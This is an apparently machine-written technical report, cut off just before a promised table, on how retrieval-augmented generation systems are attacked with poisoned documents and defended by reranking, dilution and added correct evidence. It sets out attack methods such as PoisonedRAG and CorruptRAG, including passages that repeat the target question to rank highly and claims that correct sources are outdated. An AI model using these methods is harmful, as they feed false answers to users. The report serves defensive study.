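# Defending retrieval-augmented generation against adversarial documents: reranking, source reliability and the effect of helpful evidence

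## How an adversarial document reaches an answer, and where a defence can act

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes its answer with those documents in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) introduced the name. Retrieval supplies information that a language model lacks on its own, such as events after its training data ends and the contents of a company's private files. It also lets users check an answer against its sources. However, it gives some control over the answers to anyone who can add or alter documents in the collection, even without access to the model. An adversarial document is one written or altered to make the system give a wrong answer. Many papers call such documents "poisoned".

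### One question, from corpus to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced this kind of attack, uses the example question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The system that receives the question can search a corpus, which is a collection of documents such as Wikipedia, a news archive, a company's files or the open web. Before any question arrives, the developers cut these documents into passages. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) cut English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words. The file search tool that OpenAI sells to developers uses overlapping chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

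A retriever then gives the passages similarity scores against the question. Keyword retrieval, for which BM25 is the standard formula, counts how often the question's words occur in a passage, gives rare words more weight and corrects for the passage's length. Dense retrieval compares meanings. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in Karpukhin and colleagues' system), and training pushes the embedding of a question towards those of passages that answer it. The score is the dot product of the two lists:

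sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

where E_Q encodes the question q and E_P encodes the passage p. Suppose somebody asks who the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings* is. A passage that calls Sauron a villain never uses the words "bad guy", so BM25 has trouble finding it, while an encoder can place the two expressions close together. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions under dense retrieval and for 59.1% under BM25.

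On another set, SQuAD, BM25 did better, 68.8% to 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect this is partly because annotators wrote the questions while looking at the passage, so the two share many words. An attacker who writes a passage while looking at the question should get the same benefit, and neither kind of score measures whether the passage is true.

Encoding questions and passages separately lets developers compute the passage embeddings once, in advance. This makes it practical to search millions of passages, but the comparison between question and passage is cruder. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a second scoring step that reorders a short list of candidates. The reranker is often a cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and document together. *Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes and Lightweight Encoders* (2023) contrasts it with the "dual encoder"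 of dense retrieval, which encodes them separately. OpenAI's tool rewrites the question, runs keyword and dense searches, reranks the results and by default passes on at most 20 chunks.

The k highest-ranked documents, the top-k, form the retrieval pool. Software pastes the pool into a prompt along with the question and an instruction, and the model writes its answer. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of the field, express this last step as

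y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

where y is the answer, F the model, R(q, D) the documents that the retriever takes from corpus D for question q, and P the instruction. If the pool names Sam Altman, the answer will normally be Sam Altman. The attacks at issue here leave F, R, q and P alone and change only D.

### What the attacker can change

Zou and colleagues' attacker picks a target question and a target answer (Tim Cook, in the example) and adds a few texts to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the rest of the corpus, query the language model or inspect its parameters. The attacker has the retriever's parameters in the "white-box" version, which is realistic where a developer uses a public retriever, and has no access to the retriever in the "black-box" version. Later papers make similar assumptions. In *RAGSentinel* (2026) the attacker controls only the injected documents. In *ToxicRAG* (2026)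 the attacker can inject only one document per question and cannot edit or delete existing documents. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also rule out changes to the user's question, because they regard that as a different attack.

How easily an outsider can add a document depends on the corpus. Zou and colleagues mention malicious Wikipedia edits, fake news sites and company insiders, and cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Adding a document to the open web is easy. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a BBC journalist recounts that he posted an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters on his personal website, with himself at the top, and that ChatGPT and Google were repeating it within 24 hours. A reviewed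 collection of internal manuals is harder to add to, and *ToxicRAG* explicitly leaves open whether any particular deployment grants the write access that its experiments assume.

A less obvious assumption is that the attacker knows the question in advance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 64 papers on attacks in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In 33 of them, the attacker fixes the targets beforehand. In the other 31, the attack aims for an aggregate effect, such as tilting the answers to any future question about some topic. Only two of the 56 papers on defences address aggregate attacks, so nearly all the evidence on defences concerns questions the attacker chose in advance.

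The attacker may also be adaptive, meaning that they know the defence and write documents to pass it. *RAGSentinel* tests its filter against an attacker who knows the whole algorithm but cannot query the model it relies on or see which documents the filter removes. According to Xu and colleagues, few defences have been tested against adaptive attackers.

### Two conditions for a successful attack

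Zou and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses texts to inject so that the model, given the k texts retrieved from the enlarged corpus, returns the target answer for as many target questions as possible. Solving this directly is very hard, so they break it into two conditions that each injected text should meet. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the top k for the target question, since otherwise it never enters the prompt. The generation condition is that the model gives the target answer when this text is its only context. Later work has kept both conditions, sometimes under other names. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) calls them retrievability and generation effectiveness.

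Some of the comparison attacks in *PoisonedRAG* meet only one of the two conditions, so they test whether both matter. On Natural Questions, five texts were injected per question and five were retrieved. Texts that repeated the question and made no claim filled all five retrieved places but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts optimised to force the target answer, without regard for the retriever, were never retrieved and produced it 2% of the time. PoisonedRAG's black-box texts, built to meet both conditions, made up 96% of the retrieved texts and produced the attacker's answer for 97% of the questions.

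Zou and colleagues also injected plain false passages with nothing added to help them rank. On Natural Questions, these made up 48% of the pool and succeeded for 69% of the questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, they made up 99% of the pool and succeeded for every question. An ordinary article on the right subject can therefore meet the retrieval condition unaided, and a filter that looks for signs of tampering with the ranking would find none.

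The generation condition is more a rule of thumb than a strict condition, because it applies to an adversarial text alone in the prompt. A real pool may also hold helpful documents, meaning documents that support the correct answer, and a text that produces the attacker's answer on its own may fail alongside them. When Zou and colleagues varied the number of adversarial texts in a pool of five, the attack succeeded more often as that number rose, and its success rate was very high once more than three of the five were adversarial.

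### False claims and embedded instructions

A document can carry a false claim, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, or an instruction to the model, such as a command to ignore the other documents, which is known as prompt injection. Tran and colleagues call the first kind of document "misleading evidence" and the second an "instruction-bearing payload".

Injected instructions and false claims call for different defences. A command to a language model is out of place in an encyclopedia article, and Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms. A false claim looks like any other sentence, so showing that it is false requires other evidence. Xu and colleagues point out that detecting injected instructions does not by itself stop corpus poisoning. *RAGuard* (2026) offers a layered defence against fabricated facts and accordingly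 excludes instruction injection from its scope.

These results don't show that either technique is generally more dangerous. With Google's PaLM 2, since withdrawn, Zou and colleagues measured a success rate on Natural Questions of 62% for injected instructions and 97% for their false claims. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Zhang and colleagues measured 94% for instructions and 62% for Zou and colleagues' black-box attack with false claims. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower figure for false claims to the change of model. They are probably right, but instructions also made up more of the pool than false claims did in their experiment (91% against 73%). From here on, this report discusses only false claims, except where a test mixes the two.

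### Attack success, accuracy and abstention

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Accuracy is the share it answers correctly. Both measures require a rule for when two answers count as the same. Zou and colleagues count a success whenever the target answer appears anywhere in the output, so "It is not Tim Cook" would count if the target were "Tim Cook". They compared this rule with human judgment and found modest differences. For GPT-4, the ASR was 97% by the rule and 92% by human judgment. Zhang and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini judge the answers.

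ASR and accuracy need not add up to 100%, because a system can also give a wrong answer that nobody planted, or abstain by replying that it does not know. Consider ten invented questions, all of them targeted, and two invented defences:

| Outcome | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Attacker's answer | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Some other wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
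| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **ASR** | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| **Accuracy** | 20% | 80% | 30% |

The two defences would look equal in a paper that reported only ASR. Defence B might be a filter so strict that it removes the correct documents along with the false ones, leaving the model no evidence to answer from. A system that abstains on every question has an ASR of zero. Whether five abstentions are a bad result depends on the use. Most people would prefer them to five wrong answers about a drug dose, but they might make a customer help desk product worthless. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested defences against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. The TrustRAG defence cut the ASR to 5% with an accuracy of 68%, so 27% of the answers were neither correct nor the attacker's.

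Accuracy under attack should also be compared with accuracy without an attack. Zou and colleagues' system answered 70% of their Natural Questions targets correctly with no attack, so a defence that reached 68% on those targets would have recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the attack. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker wants the system to refuse, so "I don't know" counts towards the ASR.

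Comparing ASRs from different papers is risky even when the papers study the same attack, as the 97% and 62% above illustrate. Xu and colleagues conclude that headline figures cannot be ranked directly when studies use different targets, attacker budgets and metrics.

### How much of the pool an attacker can fill

Two numbers recur in almost every experiment: k, the number of documents retrieved, and N, the number of adversarial documents injected per question. The attacker's largest possible share of the pool is min(N, k)/k. *PoisonedRAG* sets both to 5 by default. Holding N at 5 and retrieving more documents gives

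| Documents retrieved (k) | Most that can be adversarial | Largest adversarial share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% |

These values of k are within ordinary practice. The search service in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide returns up to 10 results by default and up to 50 on request. At k = 5 the attacker can shut out every correct document, and the model cannot recover the missing information by reading the prompt more carefully. At k = 50 at least 45 places go to other documents, although these may not contain the right answer. Zou and colleagues found that their attack was weaker at that setting but did not disappear.

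The attacker's share of the corpus, by contrast, is a poor guide to the risk. Zou and colleagues' Natural Questions corpus held about 2.7 million texts. The five texts added for a question made up roughly two in a million, yet they nearly filled the retrieved pool.

Some defences depend on most of the retrieved documents being honest. *RAGSentinel* assumes that adversarial documents make up strictly less than half of the retrieved set. If there are N = 5 adversarial documents and all of them are retrieved, the set size k must be at least 11. Where a system splits its documents into passages, the count should be of passages, because one long adversarial page cut into overlapping chunks could take several places in the pool.

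### Where a defence can act

A defender can protect the corpus by controlling who adds documents, recording where each one came from and removing those that later prove false. At the ranking stage, a reranker can favour credible sources, or documents that others corroborate, over documents that merely resemble the question. A filter can then discard suspect documents before the model receives them. *GuardRAG* (2026) works at this point, between retrieval and generation, and needs no extra training or additional calls to the language model. Finally, a defender can change how the model reads the remaining documents, for example by having it answer from each one separately and then combine the answers, so that one false document spoils only one answer.

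Defences at the corpus, ranking and selection stages target the retrieval condition by keeping the adversarial document out of the prompt. Defences that change how the model reads the retrieved documents target the generation condition. Published catalogues divide the pipeline more finely. For example, *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) lists 72 mitigations across eight attack surfaces. Tran and colleagues add a traceback stage, which identifies the documents responsible for a wrong answer after it has appeared, so that the corpus can be cleaned.

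Xu and colleagues count 64 attack papers, 42 of which describe attacks that start at the corpus. Of the 56 defence papers they count, only 4 describe defences that act there; 12 cover defences at retrieval, 21 cover defences after it, and the other 19 deal with protecting confidential data. This may be partly because anyone can test a filter on a public dataset, while controls on who may add a document need a real corpus and an organisation to run it. Developers of a system that searches the open web cannot control who adds documents, so they can act only when the system ranks, selects and reads them.

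## Retrieving more documents and adding correct ones

Five false passages in a corpus of millions can determine an answer because they nearly fill the retrieval pool. One defense is dilution, which raises the share of helpful documents so that the false ones have less influence. A defender can try this without detecting the attack, either by retrieving more documents from the existing corpus or by adding correct documents to it.

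Dilution can work in the ranking or in the prompt. In the ranking, helpful documents can outscore adversarial ones and push them out of the top-k, so the model never receives them. This is displacement. In the prompt, the model receives both kinds and has to choose between them, which is competition in context. Zou and colleagues give an example of competition from their own failed attacks. When asked who wrote the song "What Child Is This?", GPT-4 correctly answered William Chatterton Dix, who was credited in an ordinary passage, although the attacker's passage in the same pool credited John Newton. Because displacement depends on the retriever and competition on the language model, a defence that relies on one can fail where the other would have worked.

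### Retrieving more from the existing corpus

Zou and colleagues tested the first method against PoisonedRAG under the name "knowledge expansion". They kept N at 5 and raised k to 50, so adversarial texts made up about 10% of the pool. On HotpotQA the attack still succeeded for 41% of the questions in the black-box version and 43% in the white-box version, compared with 99% and 94% at k = 5. The success rate rose again when the attacker injected more than five texts per question. These figures come from PaLM 2 and are not estimates for a current system, but the likely reason for the weak protection still applies.

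That reason is visible in the results of their test that varied the number of adversarial texts in a pool of five. On Natural Questions, black-box texts produced the attacker's answer for 48% of the questions when there was one in the pool, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. On HotpotQA, a single adversarial text among five succeeded 54% of the time. Going from one adversarial text in five to five in fifty halved the adversarial share and added 41 other documents, but lowered the success rate on HotpotQA by only 13 points.

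Most of those other documents probably did not answer the question. In RAG Security Bench, Zhang, Xin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the top five results on Natural Questions without an attack. For most questions, only one of the five supported the correct answer. Most attacks stayed highly effective when they raised k on the same corpus, which they also attribute to the scarcity of correct documents, since the extra places go to irrelevant ones. A passage about the history of Christmas carols does not contradict a false claim about who wrote one. The ratio of adversarial to helpful documents therefore matters more than the adversarial share of the whole pool.

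Retrieving more documents can even help the attacker. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, compared pools of k = 2, 3 and 5 documents, using an attack that writes one adversarial passage per question. An adversarial passage was about 4 percentage points more likely to reach the pool at k = 3 than at k = 2, and 9 points more likely at k = 5. With the keyword retriever BM25, the attack also tended to succeed more often as k grew. These results are consistent with those of Zou and colleagues, whose five adversarial texts already held the top ranks, so that retrieving more added only other documents. A single adversarial passage may rank lower, and one that ranks fourth is retrieved at k = 5 but not at k = 3.

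Zou and colleagues also mention that long prompts take a lot of computation, but they don't give a figure. The increase can be roughly estimated from the 800-token chunks that OpenAI's file search tool uses by default. Five chunks come to 4,000 tokens and fifty come to 40,000, so the model would process ten times as much retrieved text for every question, including those that nobody attacks. Providers that charge by the token would charge ten times as much for that text. A later defence, in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), also expands the set of retrieved documents, as one part of a larger procedure.

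### Adding correct documents to the corpus

If helpful documents are scarce, a defender can add some. RAG Security Bench tests this on five question-answering datasets. For each of 100 targeted questions per dataset, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that support the correct answer, five per question in a medium expansion and 30 in a large one. Zhang, Xin and colleagues put the question at the start of every text to raise its similarity score. Black-box PoisonedRAG uses the same method, so in these experiments the defender's and attacker's documents compete for retrieval on equal terms.

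The table below gives their results on Natural Questions for three attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed CorruptRAG to succeed with a single document (*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2025). That document states the correct answer but describes it as outdated. The AS variant uses a fixed template for this, and in the AK variant a language model rewrites the template as an ordinary-sounding statement.

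| Helpful texts added per question | Attack | Adversarial share of the pool | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% | 62% | 27% |
| None | CorruptRAG-AS | 86% | 89% | 6% |
| None | CorruptRAG-AK | 95% | 88% | 4% |
| 5 | PoisonedRAG, black-box | 48% | 11% | 65% |
| 5 | CorruptRAG-AS | 7% | 14% | 81% |
| 5 | CorruptRAG-AK | 40% | 50% | 36% |
| 30 | PoisonedRAG, black-box | 19% | 3% | 89% |
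| 30 | CorruptRAG-AS | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 30 | CorruptRAG-AK | 17% | 20% | 74% |

The benchmark reports the third column as a retrieval F1 score, which combines precision (the share of retrieved texts that are adversarial) with recall (the share of injected texts that the system retrieves). If a of the N injected texts appear among the k retrieved,

precision = a/k, recall = a/N, F1 = 2a/(k + N)

and with N = k = 5 the F1 score is simply a/5, the adversarial share of the pool. The formula also reveals something about the CorruptRAG rows. An attacker with one text and a pool of five could score at most 2/6, or 33%. Since CorruptRAG scores 100% on HotpotQA, the benchmark must have injected five copies or variants of it per question, more than its designers intended it to need.

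Five helpful texts cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%, but CorruptRAG-AK's only from 88% to 50%. On MS MARCO, a set of Bing queries, 30 helpful texts per question cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 81% to 8%, but CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded for 44% of the questions.

The third column helps to show where each attack became less effective. CorruptRAG-AS was weakened mostly in the ranking, since almost none of its texts reached the pool once the corpus held five helpful texts per question. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AK had similar shares of the pool, 48% and 40%, but the model gave CorruptRAG-AK's answer more than four times as often as PoisonedRAG's. That difference must come mainly from how the model weighs the documents it receives.

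Accuracy recovered less than you would expect from the ASR. With five helpful texts per question, the system answered 98% of the targeted questions correctly when there was no attack and 65% under PoisonedRAG. The attack succeeded on 11% of the questions but lowered accuracy by 33 points, because on another 24% the system gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's.

### How much is displacement and how much is competition

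In the benchmark's main experiment, the pool holds five texts, so adding helpful texts changes both which texts the retriever returns and what the model has to choose between. A small experiment by Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) makes it possible to separate these effects. Their poster at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC), *Anti-Knowledge Corruption*, tests a defence they call document augmentation. On Natural Questions, they added five benign texts to counter five adversarial ones, using pools of two sizes.

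| Documents retrieved (k) | Adversarial texts injected | Benign texts added | Precision | Recall | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 99% | 65% |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 59% | 98% | 84% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 42% | 42% | 31% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 99% | 83% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 49% | 98% | 42% |

At k = 10 there is room for all ten planted texts. Recall of the adversarial texts stayed at 98%, so the benign texts displaced almost none of them and instead replaced ordinary passages from the corpus. The attack success rate still fell from 83% to 42%, entirely because the benign texts competed with the adversarial ones in the context.

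At k = 5, ten texts compete for five places. Recall dropped from 96% to 42%, so the average number of adversarial texts in the pool fell from 4.8 to 2.1, and the success rate fell from 98% to 31%. Displacement seems to explain only about a third of the fall in the success rate. With no benign texts added, the success rate was 65% with one adversarial text in the pool and 84% with about three, which suggests roughly 75% with two. Zou and colleagues measured 76% for two. Replacing adversarial texts with ordinary passages would thus have lowered the success rate by about 23 points. The remaining 44 or so come from the replacements contradicting the attacker. This is only an estimate from averages, and the poster's table does not name the language model or the number of questions. But like the k = 10 result, it suggests that helpful documents lower the success rate more by contradicting the attacker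 than by displacing adversarial texts.

The effects of the two dilution methods therefore do not simply add up. Raising k from 5 to 10 lowered the attack success rate from 98% to 83% without the benign texts, but raised it from 31% to 42% with them, because the larger pool included adversarial texts that the smaller one had kept out. Zhang, Xin and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they varied k on their expanded datasets. A larger pool included more adversarial texts, but most attacks did not become more effective because the model also received plenty of correct evidence. Only the two CorruptRAG variants succeeded more often as k increased, on the medium expansion of Natural Questions.

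A small k can be risky even after a defender has added helpful documents, because it gives the ranking more influence over the answer. This benefits an attacker who can write passages that outrank the helpful ones. A small k also omits evidence that some questions need, such as HotpotQA questions that draw on several documents.

### One document against several

Most of these experiments give the attacker five documents per question, but controlling one is more realistic. *DenialRAG* (2026) points out that an attacker may be able to edit a public paragraph or create one indexed page without being able to coordinate several. In principle, a single document should be the easiest attack to dilute.

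Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this against a defence that they call correct knowledge expansion. They had GPT-4o-mini write five texts supporting the correct answer to each targeted question, added them to the corpus and retrieved ten documents. The attacker had one text per question, and GPT-4o-mini gave the answers. The success rates before and after were:

| Attack (one text per question) | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
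|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 69% → 14% | 83% → 1% | 69% → 17% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 97% → 80% | 98% → 74% | 92% → 72% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 95% → 81% | 97% → 74% | 96% → 77% |

The defence reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to 1% on HotpotQA, although the paper's text gives this figure right beside the Natural Questions results. On the other two datasets, 14% and 17% of the attacks still succeeded.

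The "before" figures also match the paper's main experiment, which retrieved five documents, while the defence retrieved ten. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of retrieving more documents with that of the added texts. For CorruptRAG this hardly matters, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues found similar success rates at every pool size from 5 to 30, even though its single text is about 3% of a pool of 30. For PoisonedRAG, some of the improvement may come from the larger pool.

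On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG still succeeded about 41% of the time with 50 retrieved documents, while a weaker version of the attack succeeded 1% of the time against five added texts written to support the correct answer. The difference may arise because an ordinary helpful passage usually holds only part of the answer to a HotpotQA question, whereas an adversarial passage states a complete one. A text written to support the correct answer removes that advantage. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments use different models and different numbers of adversarial texts.

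CorruptRAG is the more worrying case. If the retriever found all five helpful texts, they outnumbered the adversarial one by at least five to one, yet the attack still succeeded about three times in four. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute its strength to the tendency of language models to give more weight to recent information. The form of the claim probably matters too. When PoisonedRAG's passage states that Brazil hosted the first World Cup and five others state that Uruguay did, the model can go with the majority. CorruptRAG's passage states that many sources name Uruguay but are out of date. Five sources naming Uruguay are consistent with that claim, so adding a sixth does little to discredit it. A helpful document would have to include a reason to treat it as current, or to treat the adversarial source as unreliable.

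These results seem to conflict with those from RAG Security Bench, where five helpful texts cut CorruptRAG-AS's success rate to 14%, compared with 80% here. The most likely explanation is pool size. The benchmark retrieved five documents, and the helpful texts, each opening with the question, displaced the attacker's. Retrieving ten left room for both, and CorruptRAG succeeds when the model reads both. This fits the benchmark's finding that CorruptRAG is more successful with a larger pool once helpful texts are present. However, Baolei Zhang is the first author of both papers, so the same comparison from another group would be useful.

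How well correct documents compete with adversarial ones also depends on the model that reads them. RAG Security Bench tested ten language models on the original Natural Questions corpus and found all of them vulnerable, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted the attacks markedly better than the rest. Most of the figures above come from PaLM 2 or GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may weigh conflicting documents better. A developer would have to measure this for the model in use, preferably with both an attack that only contradicts the opposing evidence and one that dismisses it.

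### A second copy of the corpus

In the experiments above, the defender writes documents for particular questions. Pereira and colleagues examined a more general kind of redundancy, in which the system also searches a second database. They tested all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three values of k, two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps, two language models and three database arrangements. The arrangements were one poisoned database, one poisoned and one clean database, and two poisoned databases. The second database held the same dataset as the first, so it added copies of the original documents but no new evidence.

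They then used linear regression to estimate each factor's effect on the outcome, averaged over the others. Adding a clean second database raised the rate of correct answers by 6.0 percentage points, lowered the ASR by 4.4 points, and moved the adversarial passage down the ranking by about 1.7 places on average. Poisoning the second database as well lowered the rate of correct answers by 6.6 points and raised the ASR by 6.2. Two poisoned databases were therefore slightly worse than one, with a correct-answer rate 0.6 points lower and an ASR 1.8 points higher.

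An adversarial passage usually still reached the pool when the clean database was present, and Pereira and colleagues conclude that adding this database mainly affects how strongly the passage competes with clean evidence. The benefit was modest compared with the effects of the other factors they tested. Replacing BM25 with a graph-based retriever, which follows links between related documents, lowered the ASR by 14 points, and the choice between the two language models shifted it by 17. The study used a selected set of 100 pairs of similar questions across HotpotQA and MS MARCO, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other collections.

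Still, duplication alone gave a 6-point gain, and the defender did not need to know anything about the attacker's questions to get it. A second, independent source on the same subjects might do better because it could supply correct answers that the first lacks, but it might also introduce new errors.

### Knowing the questions in advance

The large reductions in ASR come from experiments in which the defender knows which questions the attacker has targeted. A real defender does not have this information. The expanded corpora in RAG Security Bench contain helpful texts only for the 100 questions under attack. The Natural Questions corpus grew by exactly 500 texts in the medium expansion and 3,000 in the large one. The poster and the correct knowledge expansion test also add their texts for each targeted question.

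Adding correct documents for every question is a much larger job. The benchmark's version of Natural Questions has 91,535 queries. Five texts for each would add about 458,000 documents, or 17% of the corpus, and 30 for each would add about 2.7 million, more than doubling it. Even this would cover only questions that somebody has already written down. The attacker has the easier task because they need to outweigh the helpful documents on only one question, while the defender has to protect every question.

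The defender must also know the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini could write the helpful texts because the experimenters used questions with established answers. But developers often use retrieval when the answer is recent, private or disputed and the model cannot supply it. A defender who has a verified answer has more direct options than dilution, such as checking retrieved documents against it or returning it to the user.

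The objection is weaker for systems with a narrow subject. A hospital or a tax office can predict many of the questions it will receive, can tell which wrong answers would do the most harm, and already has authoritative documents on those questions. It could make sure that several passages state each important answer plainly, in the words people use when they ask. This would be fairly similar to the expanded datasets, but the benefit might be smaller because ordinary documents do not begin with the user's question. On Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues' false passages were retrieved only half as often without the question at the start, and there is no reason to expect a different result for true passages.

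A defender could use user complaints to decide where to add documents. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe RAGForensics, which starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the top documents for the question, has a language model judge whether each one pushes towards the wrong answer, removes those that do, and repeats the search until none remain in the top results. If the retrieval-augmented system still gives the same wrong answer, they conclude that no attack caused it and add a correct text to the corpus, written so that the retriever will rank it among the top results.

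This removes the need to guess which questions matter, but it protects only the people who ask after someone has complained. It also relies on users noticing wrong answers, and someone who asks about an unfamiliar drug or an obscure regulation may have no way of knowing that the answer is wrong. In their experiments, Zhang, Liu and colleagues produced the complaints themselves by collecting 50 questions per attack for which the system had given the attacker's answer.

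## Helpful and adversarial documents in health questions: the Waterloo experiments

Most of the experiments so far used trivia questions and helpful texts written by a language model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the University of Waterloo in Canada, ran a test closer to real advice. They gave language models health questions along with web pages that human assessors had judged right or wrong, and also used adversarial documents that imitate such pages. In most of the experiments they picked the documents instead of running a search, so those results show how documents compete within the model's context, but not whether adversarial documents displace helpful ones from the search results.

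Health questions also differ from trivia about little-known facts because language models can already answer most of them correctly. With no document, GPT-4.1 answered 88.9% of the general health questions correctly. If it answers wrongly when given a document, the document has usually overridden an answer that would have been correct. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) cites several earlier studies outside medicine in which text in the prompt suppressed what a model had learned in training.

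### Questions and pages that people judged

The questions come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of search evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. TREC's Health Misinformation track tested whether search engines could rank correct health information above incorrect information.

*Overview of the TREC 2020 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Rizvi and colleagues, 2020) describes an edition about COVID-19 that used news articles from January to April 2020 as its documents. A typical question was whether ibuprofen can worsen the disease. The official answer was the question writer's best understanding of medical consensus at the time, and TREC (2020) noted that some facts had become clearer since the articles appeared. A few of the articles counted as wrong may therefore have reported what experts suspected in March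 2020.

The 2021 edition covered treatments in general, such as putting ice on a burn (the official answer is not to). Its documents were more than a billion English web pages from April 2019. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker explain in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* that NIST assessors rated each page's usefulness and credibility, and whether it supported the treatment or advised against it. The assessors were not to refer to the official answer while rating. The organisers then combined the ratings into a scale on which a wrong page scores lower the more credible it looks. The scale runs from 12, for a very useful, correct and highly credible page, down to −3, for a useful and highly credible page that is wrong.

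Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, selected the pages that the Waterloo experiments use. For each question they took up to ten of the most helpful pages and up to ten of the most harmful, and dropped questions that lacked either. This left 22 COVID-19 questions with 193 helpful and 121 harmful pages, and 27 general health questions with 229 helpful and 175 harmful pages.

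Assessors judged all the harmful pages to be credible as well as wrong. For the COVID-19 pages, TREC (2020) told its assessors to count a page as not credible if it was an advertisement, gave a personal opinion on a forum or contradicted well-known medical consensus. The selection therefore leaves out most crude quackery, and the remaining pages are probably harder to dismiss than average health misinformation.

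### Six kinds of adversarial document

Bigdeli and colleagues also created the adversarial documents, originally to study search rankings. A language model wrote six documents for every helpful page, one of each kind. In few-shot adversarial prompting (FSAP), the model receives a few harmful pages as examples.

| Kind | Material the language model works from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | A harmful page on the same question | The same claims in a more persuasive style |
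| Paraphraser | A harmful page on the same question | The same claims in different words |
| Fact-Inversion | A helpful page | A copy with its factual claims reversed |
| FSAP-InterQ | Harmful pages on other questions | A new document in the style of the examples |
| FSAP-IntraQ | Harmful pages on the same question | A new document in the style of the examples |
| Liar | Only the question and the wrong answer | A new document from scratch |

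None of these documents needs a copy of the user's question at the top, as PoisonedRAG's black-box texts do. A filter can spot a repeated question, which is partly why Amirshahi and colleagues chose these documents. Bigdeli and colleagues had GPT-4o look for signs of manipulation in the documents it had written. It failed to flag 94.3% of the FSAP-InterQ documents on general health and 82.9% of those on COVID-19.

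### Wordings, models and grading

Amirshahi and colleagues put every question to the models in three wordings. The neutral wording is the original question, for example whether the drug Dupixent can treat eczema (it can). The consistent wording presupposes the right answer and the inconsistent wording the wrong one. Both of these come from two templates. In the first, the user says a doctor has recommended the treatment and asks how it works. In the second, the user has heard that the treatment works, doesn't believe it and asks for agreement. The doctor template is therefore the consistent wording for an effective treatment such as Dupixent, and the sceptical template is the consistent wording for a useless one. Only the doctor template invokes a doctor's authority, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the presupposition.

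The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and three models with downloadable weights: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3 8B Instruct. GPT-5 came out shortly before the submission deadline, so it was included only in the single-document tests. All the results for mixtures come from GPT-4.1.

Another model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each answer and classified its stance on the treatment. An answer counted as correct if its stance matched the official one. As a check, GPT-4o-mini classified all the answers again. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90 for the COVID-19 questions and 0.82 for the general ones. Agreement was high, but two language models could make the same mistakes, and Amirshahi and colleagues recommend adding human judges in future work. Their measure, which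 they call ground-truth alignment, corresponds to accuracy. It counts an answer that takes no side as wrong, just like one that repeats the false claim, and they don't report a separate attack success rate.

### One document at a time

In the simplest experiment, the model received the question and one document. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with the neutral wording.

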